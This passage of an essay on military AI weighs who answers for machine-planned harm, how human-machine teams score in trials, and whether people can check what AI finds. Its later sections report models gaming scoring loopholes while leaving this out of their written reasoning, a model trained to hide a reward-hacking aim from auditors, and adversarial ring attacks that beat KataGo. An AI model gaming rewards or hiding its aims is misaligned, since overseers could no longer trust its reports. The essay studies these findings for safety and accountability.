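- A frightened dog makes its own mistake, but a fault in networked software can spread to many vehicles at once.
- Dogs fail because of fear or excitement. AI systems fail because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, so handlers have to look for different warning signs.
- Soldiers may become too attached. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with the software and loading it onto vehicles that they can afford to lose.
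- A dog can show sincere loyalty, but it is unclear how an AI system could be sincere.

The claim about familiarity is the most doubtful part. Wood concedes in a footnote that people who know their pets well do not always predict their behaviour well, and that some technical knowledge is needed. He also wants handlers to view AI systems as collaborators even if the systems are not really agents, which could mislead the handlers. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function. The soldiers might easily conclude that the vehicle has bonded with the sergeant, and a handler who believed this would look for the fault in the wrong place.

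In the road case, the handler would be the staff officer who ran the planner, and would have to answer for relying on it in a situation that was new to it. An officer who had spent months trying to make the planner fail might well have noticed that it never avoided civilian harm. But the staff officer could fairly take responsibility only if the army had allowed that much time. The Department of War's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of their release would leave a handler very little time for this.

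### Agreeing to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that neither the programmer nor the machine can be responsible for what a truly autonomous robot does. They think he overlooked that someone could agree in advance to be responsible. A president or general would sign a "blank check" for whatever the robots did, as a condition of holding office. The signature would have to be voluntary and informed. If no one was willing to sign, the army should not deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, but think this kind of agreement would remove Sparrow's reason for banning them.

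Champagne and Tonkens admit that the proposal relies on the same mechanism as scapegoating, since it assigns blame to someone who may have no causal connection to the act. They argue that consent makes it fair. A ship's captain likewise accepts responsibility for the crew's conduct as part of the job, and gets authority and prestige in return. Champagne and Tonkens would also give the person who signed credit for the robots' successes.

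Consent can make it fair to impose burdens on someone, but it does not make that person guilty. A father who volunteers to serve his daughter's prison sentence has not committed her crime. Champagne and Tonkens are more convincing about the decision to deploy, because a general who knowingly sends out unpredictable robots helps cause what they do, and would bear some responsibility even without agreeing to accept it.

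Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard are more restrictive. They call this kind of acceptance a "moral gambit", in which a person takes responsibility for an unpredictable weapon while hoping that nothing goes wrong. They think this is permissible with non-lethal systems but not with lethal ones, because accepting blame afterwards does not justify risking other people's lives.

A signature might still make leaders more careful. An army might find a new person to sign after each disaster, but Champagne and Tonkens expect that candidates would become harder to find as the disasters mounted. They also say that if someone was coerced into signing, the person who coerced them would be responsible instead of the signer. In an army it may be hard to tell coercion from ambition, especially if officers who refuse to sign do not get promoted.

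Nobody in the road case signed anything. If the head of the army had signed before issuing the planner, that person would be responsible for the deaths themselves, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. The same would be true if the planner had changed a radio frequency and killed people through a freak chain of events. Under most of the other views, nobody would be responsible in that case. The blank check therefore covers more harms than those views do, but it has the weakest connection to fault.

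### The gap as an institution's choice

Filler thinks that if no one is accountable for what an AI system does, an institution has either chosen or negligently allowed that. He warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation checks let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not really their decision. In his view, a commander who acts on an algorithm's output without questioning it is no better than one who orders fire on an unverified report.

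He separates accountability from traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output. Logs can show what information the system used and which options it rejected, and they may be better evidence than an officer's memory, but someone still has to answer for the decision. With an opaque planner, the logs might show that it ranked the power cut first but not why.

Filler divides responsibility among developers, operators, commanders and states, according to what each has authority over. Over the life of the planner in the road case, the division might look like this:

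| Stage | Who is responsible | What they would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | A reward that ignored civilian deaths |
| Approval | The state and the officials who cleared the planner | Requiring no test for civilian harm |
| Planning | The staff who operated it | Not asking where residents would go |
| Authorisation | The commander | Approving the plan without that answer |
| Review | The army | Leaving the reward unchanged for the next operation |

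Filler does not distinguish what an institution can decide from what it can't. An army can always decide who must explain a disaster and bear the consequences, so it can close an accountability gap. But it cannot make someone deserve blame by writing their name on a form. If everyone took reasonable care and civilians died through something no one could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame.

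Filler could reply that an army which fields a system it cannot predict has not taken reasonable care. He holds that commanders may not use a system that they cannot reliably understand in the situation they face. This reply is persuasive for many of the cases that worry Matthias and Sparrow, but not all, since even a well-understood system can cause a freak accident. He also does not think that refusing AI always leaves a commander free of blame. If a tightly limited AI system would probably spare more civilians than a slower human process, a commander who rejects it to feel morally safe also accepts avoidable harm.

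### The person nearest the machine

All of these views could lead an army to blame whoever was closest when things went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its passenger in difficult traffic, leaving the passenger formally in charge but with no time to work out what is happening.

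This objection applies especially to the handler view, because that view assigns responsibility to a clearly identified person who may be quite junior. An army could make a lieutenant the handler of a planning system that arrived last week, under a commander who wants an answer in five minutes. The lieutenant's title would then do more to protect superiors from blame than to protect civilians from harm.

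Defenders can reply that responsibility must come with the means to exercise it. Wood wants handlers to have a say in retraining the system and the authority to halt an attack. For human control to be meaningful, operators also need enough time and information to make a real decision. If an army withholds these, the operator has a good excuse, but the people who withheld them are still responsible.

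Some writers also assign blame to senior people. Simpson and Müller expect those responsible for unjust killings by robots to include senior officers and politicians, and Champagne and Tonkens want a high-ranking person to sign to accept responsibility. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they knew too little and had too little control, which pushes accountability down the hierarchy. He answers that leaders had a duty to find out. These replies are good in principle, but the senior officers with the most to lose from them often have a say in who investigates.

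An inquiry can spot a crumple zone by asking whether another competent officer, with the same information and time, would probably have made the same decision. If so, the people who arranged the decision that way are probably mainly at fault. The test can be too lenient, because a whole staff can share a bad habit. In the road case, any officer could have asked where people would go when the lights went out, so the commander deserves some blame for not asking. But nobody at that headquarters could be expected to know that the planner's reward ignored civilian deaths unless the people who built or approved the planner had told them. If an inquiry looked only at the commander, other headquarters would go on using a planner with the same reward.

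## How human-machine teams have performed in tests

An army is justified in combining its staff with a machine planner only if the team does better than both the staff alone and the planner alone. Comparing the staff's performance with and without the planner is not enough to show this, because the staff could do better with the planner and still do worse than the planner alone.

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, and its human partner can correct 6 of its 10 errors. If the human overrides only those 6, the team scores 96. If the human also overrides 10 correct answers, the team scores

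90 + 6 − 10 = 86

which is below the machine alone. The human was right to intervene 6 times, and the team would still have done better if the human had gone home.

More generally, let m be the share of cases the machine gets right, g the share of its errors that the human corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the human spoils. The team beats the machine only if

f < g(1 − m) / m

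If the machine is right 90% of the time (m = 0.9) and the human corrects 60% of its errors (g = 0.6), the human can spoil up to 6.7% of the machine's correct answers before the team does worse than the machine alone. If the machine's accuracy rises to 99% and g stays the same, the limit falls to 0.6%. The human must therefore be more careful about overruling a more accurate machine. The team must also beat the human alone, so a team score of 96 would fail if the human could score 97 unaided.

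If law or ethics rules out using the machine alone, an army can reasonably settle for a team that performs better than its people do alone, but it should not claim that the team also performs better than the machine alone.

### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

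On average, human-machine teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than humans working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would outscore about 74% of people working without AI. But teams scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, which is a small difference by the usual conventions.

Teams lost 0.27 when they had to choose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain itself could be due to chance, since only 34 of the comparisons involved creation. In military planning, a staff drafts options and a commander picks one. These results give more reason to hope that machines will help with the drafting than with the choice.

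It made an even bigger difference who was stronger to begin with. When the human was better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research project illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

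Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision, so even people who were bad at the task decided when to ignore the AI.

The standard is a little harsh, because researchers identify the better of the two after seeing the results. Someone who had to choose one arrangement for both of these tasks, without knowing who was stronger at which, would do best with the team, which averages 79.5%, against 73% for the AI and 68% for the human. Someone who had tested the arrangements on both tasks would use the team for the birds and the AI alone for the reviews, and would average 81.5%. An army can run such tests for target recognition, but will find it much harder to run them for campaign plans.

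### Stronger models, same result

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and language models have improved greatly since. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with data up to 26 October 2026. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of humans or AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall looks bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so teams may not have got worse.

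Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, fewer than 9%, included a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not that the team does better than the AI would alone.

Dividing the work seems to help, as teams did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance. Teams whose AI gave explanations also improved more on the score of the human alone, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these are correlations, and that experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

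The method calls for some caution too, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different family check more. That model largely agreed with the agents, but models from different families often make the same mistakes, as the work on correlated errors showed. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used much weaker models than an army could buy now. By the formula above, a stronger machine would make the test harder for a team to pass unless the people also got better at knowing when not to override it.

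### What happened in chess

Advocates of human-machine teams often point to chess, where for a while such teams beat computers playing alone. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, described this in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers prevented tactical blunders on both sides, which cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

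In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. Teams of people with ordinary computers did better than the strongest programs, including the supercomputer Hydra. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters they beat, but they were very good at making their programs look deeper into the right positions. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the machine.

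The teams won because the programs of that time had weaknesses that people could recognise. The programs calculated short tactical sequences very well but often misjudged slow, long-term plans. A person could leave the tactics to the program and intervene on strategy, so g was high and f could stay low. Later programs lost most of those weaknesses. Today's best engines are far stronger than any human, and a grandmaster who overrules one in a fast game is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one.

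People may still improve a little on an engine's play when they have days for each move. International correspondence chess permits engines, and its top players choose which lines the engines should examine and for how long. Most of their games end in draws, either because the players can rarely improve on the engines or because chess is a draw when both sides play well. The results can't show which explanation is right, because no engine competes in these events without a human.

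People may have more to contribute in war than in chess. A chess player and an engine both have complete information about the board, but an officer may know things that are missing from the machine's data, such as what a prisoner said or that a unit is exhausted. The officer can then correct errors that the machine cannot detect. This advantage will shrink if armies give the machine everything the staff knows.

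### The Air Force's planning sprints

The best-known military trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one step in managing an air battle, and military crews test them in a simulated fight. Most published figures come from the Air Force's public affairs staff or from officers who run the programme.

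Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, described the first DASH sprint, held that spring. American and Canadian crews worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. The officer in charge reported that crews decided seven times faster with the software, and that it produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human error. But the crews always used the software second, when they had already practised. A second group of crews that did both rounds without it would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

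The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while people produced 3 in about 16 minutes. Official statements about the software's accuracy conflict. The Air Force's release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, put it "on par with human performance". A few days later, Claude said that not all the software's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon that the software proposed without taking account of cloudy weather.

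Estimates of the machines' speed differ just as much. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, claimed in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that they were 16 times faster. Claude's figures imply that they finished 120 times faster and produced each plan 400 times faster.

The two accounts of accuracy could both be true. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 300 options would include about 90 bad ones. Even if people made mistakes just as often, three plans from a human staff would include only one or two bad ones. Ohlund also predicted that fixing one algorithm would raise the 70% to more than 90%.

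Checking the plans would use up much of the time saved. If an officer took one minute to check each of the ten plans that the software wrote in 8 seconds, the whole process would take just over 10 minutes instead of 16. That is a useful saving, but far less than a 120-fold one. The tools ranked their options, so an officer could check only the top three if the ranking was sound.

### A machine that beat the staff

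In the third sprint, in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to write complete courses of action for crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard.

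Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put the crews under stress. Some participants were quite junior, including an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The tools performed only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and none was ready for real operations.

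The comparison was also between the best of several tools and the typical human staff. The Air Force published no scores for the other tools or for the best human team. A headquarters that had to pick a tool before seeing the results might well have picked a worse one.

The 97% score is for the machine's plans and the 48% score is for people's. The Air Force gave no score for the plans that people and software settled on together, although the experiment was meant to test teaming. A human partner could have improved little on the best tool, which produced only three bad plans in every hundred. If an officer caught all three but wrongly rejected more than three of the 97 good ones, the team would do worse than the tool alone. Officers whose own plans were right about half the time might find it difficult to make so few mistakes, although judging a plan can be easier than writing one.

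People could still have added a great deal by choosing well among the valid plans, which the 97% does not measure. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If crews turned those into better plans, the team may have passed the test, but the Air Force did not publish a number that would show it.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three steps in one experiment. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an officer said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. Analysts were still working on the data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI,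 Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for the sprint that followed, only a scientist's claim that good teaming frees up an operator's mental resources.

### Wargames with and without AI

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran a wargame called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* on 28 November 2025 to test how well language models could play, explain the rules and judge the outcome of moves. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the game's three phases. In the first, AI played the whole game alone and told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. In the second, people and AI played together, and the AI taught the rules well but followed them less well. For the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

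The centre published no numbers and described no phase in which people played without AI, so readers cannot tell from the game whether the team did better than its members would have alone. But the game is consistent with the third DASH, where the best tool also depended on people tidying up its inputs first.

A closer comparison took place at the US Army's staff college on 12 November 2025. In *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, Williams, Joyce and colleagues describe two groups of 16 officers who wargamed a plan to break through an enemy's missile defences in the Pacific. A language model worked out the result of each turn, using tables of missile probabilities. The two groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while no team without AI completed more than two. On the sixth turn, the model detected a fuel shortage at a staging base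 that the logistics planners had missed.

The officers also corrected the model repeatedly. It underestimated enemy missile salvoes, and earlier versions had unacceptably favoured the American side. A staff that trusted those versions would have overrated its own plan.

The claim that output rose fivefold is generous. If the groups played separately, they averaged four or five turns each, between two and five times as many as the other teams. Williams and colleagues also count nine turns as 900, because the model simulated each one many times. Repeating a turn gives a better idea of how luck might affect it, but the officers still made decisions for only nine turns. The AI mainly replaced a slow human umpire, so the extra turns do not show that it helped anyone plan. Senior observers rated the plans highly, but instructors and students from the college wrote the article, and they do not report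 that the observers scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the same college that compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two students who had AI agents to help them analyse a mission. If two officers with AI agents can do the work of 14, staffs could be much smaller. But with only one team on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the ability of the students.

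Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a paper that urges the Pentagon to adopt AI agents faster, says there is "too little comparative evidence" and proposes that every major wargame with AI should compare staffs with and without it. Scale AI has an obvious interest in the result because it makes Donovan, the system whose flawed plan Wilcox and Metcalf saw a team defer to in July 2025. The proposal is still a good one. It would show whether the tools help a staff, but because it doesn't test the AI working alone, it would not show whether a staff using the tools does better than the AI would by itself.

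Adding that third group would make the trials much bigger. Suppose software alone produces valid plans 97% of the time and the team 98%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 3,800 independent plans from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 6,000 solutions from one tool in the second DASH would not meet this requirement, because they addressed only about 20 problems, and misreading a problem once could spoil all 300 answers to it.

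### Scoring plans that break with doctrine

None of these trials is a good test of whether machines will find strategies no officer would have thought of. Experts rely on what they know about tactics when they score a plan as viable or tactically valid, so they may reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. Expert observers thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, and Sherman opposed Grant's plan for Vicksburg, but both succeeded.

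Suppose one planner writes 100 conventional plans, of which 90 would work. Another writes 80 conventional plans, of which 72 would work, and 20 original ones, of which 19 would work. The second planner is slightly better, with 91 working plans. But if the judges recognise every sound conventional plan and reject every original one for breaking with doctrine, the first planner scores 90 and the second scores 72. Developers who wanted to do well in the next trial would have good reason to stop their systems from writing original plans.

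The judges could instead test the plan against a simulated enemy. That treats original plans more fairly, but only if the enemy behaves realistically. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* describes a wargame about an Arctic crisis in which an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés. The AI put the attachés under realistic pressure with ambiguous and deniable attacks, but it was poor at imitating the psychology of leaders, the friction between institutions and the volatile decisions typical of Russia in a crisis. A plan that would provoke the Kremlin into doing something rash might therefore look safe against such an opponent.

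Short trials also don't show how people and enemies adapt over time. Runs in the second DASH lasted 45 minutes to an hour. Nguyen said her trust in the software grew during the third DASH, which was reasonable if its plans were good. But nobody followed the crews for long enough to see whether they kept checking the software, a problem that experiments on automation bias address more directly. The enemy in a real war would also have months to study how the software behaves. If the software kept proposing infrared weapons without checking for cloud, the enemy could learn to move when the sky was overcast.

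## Whether people can understand or check what machines discover

Military staff could find the software's problem with clouds before the enemy did. They would only have to compare each proposed weapon with the weather forecast, which does not require knowing how the software works. People who discuss opaque machines often confuse this kind of checking with understanding why a strategy works or predicting what a system will do. Checking a result only requires finding out whether it does what it is supposed to do.

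Checking a discovery can be far easier than making or understanding it. Few people can see at a glance which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but it is easy to confirm that 83 × 97 does. Armies have no equivalent way to check a strategy for war.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People already know some of what machines discover. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that AlphaZero had developed internal representations of many human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

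When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as another list, v, and multiplied the two lists together entry by entry and added up the results (written v·z) to measure how strongly the concept was present. Their method had five steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
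2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rated as worse. They looked for the simplest v that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step.
3. They trained an early version of AlphaZero, which did not know the concept, on examples of it. They kept the concept only if the early version then did better on new examples.
4. They discarded concepts that they could reconstruct from human games as well as from AlphaZero's.
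5. They gave the grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles.

In symbols, the second step is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ comes from the chosen line, z⁻ₜ comes from a worse one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in v. Keeping that sum small makes most of the entries zero. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

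The third step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived. The grandmasters' scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% of a second set afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since only four people took part and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. A second group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would have helped to rule this out.

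It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing one square, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. This made a later queen sacrifice work that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. The grandmasters could follow such ideas and admired them, but the method gives no written description of a concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without anyone being able to state the rule. An officer who learned from a machine planner in this way might develop good instincts about its plans and still be unable to explain them in a briefing.

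### How professional Go changed

A much larger study suggests that people can learn from machines without a special method. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the best one that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, could find. The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

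Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points.

The players had not just memorised the machines' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by then nearly every game has reached a position no one has seen before.

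The study compares play before and after 2016, so it cannot rule out other causes, although the timing makes AI by far the most likely explanation. A more interesting weakness is that it uses KataGo to evaluate the play. If players learned mistakes from the machines along with better moves, KataGo might score those mistakes as improvements.

Go professionals also had years to test ideas against the programs and see who won, while a military staff may have only an afternoon to learn from a plan.

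### Proof without understanding

Chess players sometimes know that a move wins without understanding why. An endgame table gives the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming best play on both sides. Programs build the table backwards. They list every checkmate, then every position from which a player can give checkmate on the next move, and continue until there are no more positions to add. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The longest win takes 549 moves, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

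The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé judged that a grandmaster would do no better than a beginner in an earlier discovery of this kind, a win more than 200 moves long. Players can learn some shorter endings. In the 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne failed to win with a queen against a rook when a computer used a table to defend perfectly. He studied the ending and won a rematch with no moves to spare under the 50-move rule. No one has learned the 549-move win this way, but anyone who trusts the table can play it by following its moves.

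This case best supports Hill and Blair's view that people can reasonably act on a strategy they do not understand. But no one could build such a table for war, because it would need a complete list of the enemy's possible moves and agreement about which outcomes count as winning. A planner could at most prove that its plan wins in the simulator. An army therefore has to rely on a record of results, which can mislead even when it is very good.

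### How a superhuman record hid a flaw

The Go program KataGo had such a record. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat it. The attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy about any position. After using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program was not good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it.

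The attack exploits KataGo's weakness in judging rings of stones. The attacker places a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker then surrounds that ring from the outside. In Go, a player captures any group, including a ring, by filling all the empty points next to it. Human players see this danger easily, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring. Even when it examined ten million continuations per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

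KataGo had probably learned a method of judging a group's safety that worked for ordinary shapes but failed for rings. It learned by playing itself, so it rarely if ever met an opponent that attacked this weakness.

People could use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

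Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the flaw before. A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose that a fatal situation comes up in one ordinary game in 100,000. The chance that a test of 10,000 games never includes it is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so nine such tests in ten would find nothing wrong. But an opponent who knows about the situation can bring it about in nearly every game. A planner's record in ordinary exercises likewise shows little about how it would do against an enemy who had studied it.

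The example is partly encouraging for human checkers, since people far weaker than KataGo could see that its ring of stones was in danger. An officer might likewise notice a machine planner's worst mistake without being able to plan as well as the machine does.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began to include positions from the attack in its training. The original attacker then lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair at a later stage, along with two others. They trained new attackers against each one and let the defending programs search very deeply, with 65,536 steps per move:

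| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More training on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring strategy. The new type of network was a test of whether the old type had caused the blind spot, and its failure suggests that the cause is self-play or something more general about how neural networks learn. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw at a shallower but still superhuman setting, where one attacker won 91% of its games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

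Each repair stopped the attack it was designed for and made new attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that one attacker's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network searched sixteen times as deeply. But Go has fixed rules and few legal moves, and Tseng and colleagues expect it to be even harder to make systems robust in open-ended real settings.

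An army could make such attacks harder by keeping its planner secret, because the attackers trained by querying a copy of their target. But secrecy gives only partial protection, since the original attacker won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs it had never trained against. A planner built on a commercial language model may also share flaws with the version that anyone, including the enemy, can buy.

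### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Unlike KataGo, a planner built on a language model can produce a written explanation of its plan, and a staff could check the reasons in it. Checking them is useful only if the explanation has high fidelity, meaning that it matches what produced the plan.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether AI models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time.

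In another experiment, closer to the road case, they trained models on tasks with a loophole in the scoring. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Similarly, a planner that had found a gap in its simulator might give a plausible military rationale that left out the gap.

These results may make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took substantial reasoning to use. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used them. If a plan is so complicated that the model has to work it out in writing, the text is probably good evidence of how it did so. The text is weaker evidence of a habit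 learned in training, such as ignoring civilians, because the model can follow the habit without working anything out. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the models that armies are now buying.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to examine a model's calculations directly instead of relying on its stated reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, handled short prompts. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the school method of carrying the one.

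The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the model's computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours. A campaign plan draws on thousands of pages of maps, orders and intelligence, so a staff could not use this method to trace how a machine produced one before a battle.

Looking for a general tendency may be more realistic than explaining a particular plan. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only use the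 model as an ordinary customer would, did not find it.

An army could commission an audit like this long before it used a planner, if its contract with the builder gave auditors access to the training records. In the road case, the auditors might have discovered that the planner gave no weight to civilian deaths.

### Military explainability and testing

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. It funded about a dozen research teams, whose test problems included labelling images and playing simplified strategy games, and produced a public collection of software tools. According to a 2021 retrospective by the programme's managers, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them, and could make it worse when they took too much effort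 to follow.

People may like an explanation that is wrong, so their preference for explanations gives a commander little reassurance. The programme also ended before language models became good enough to draft battle plans.

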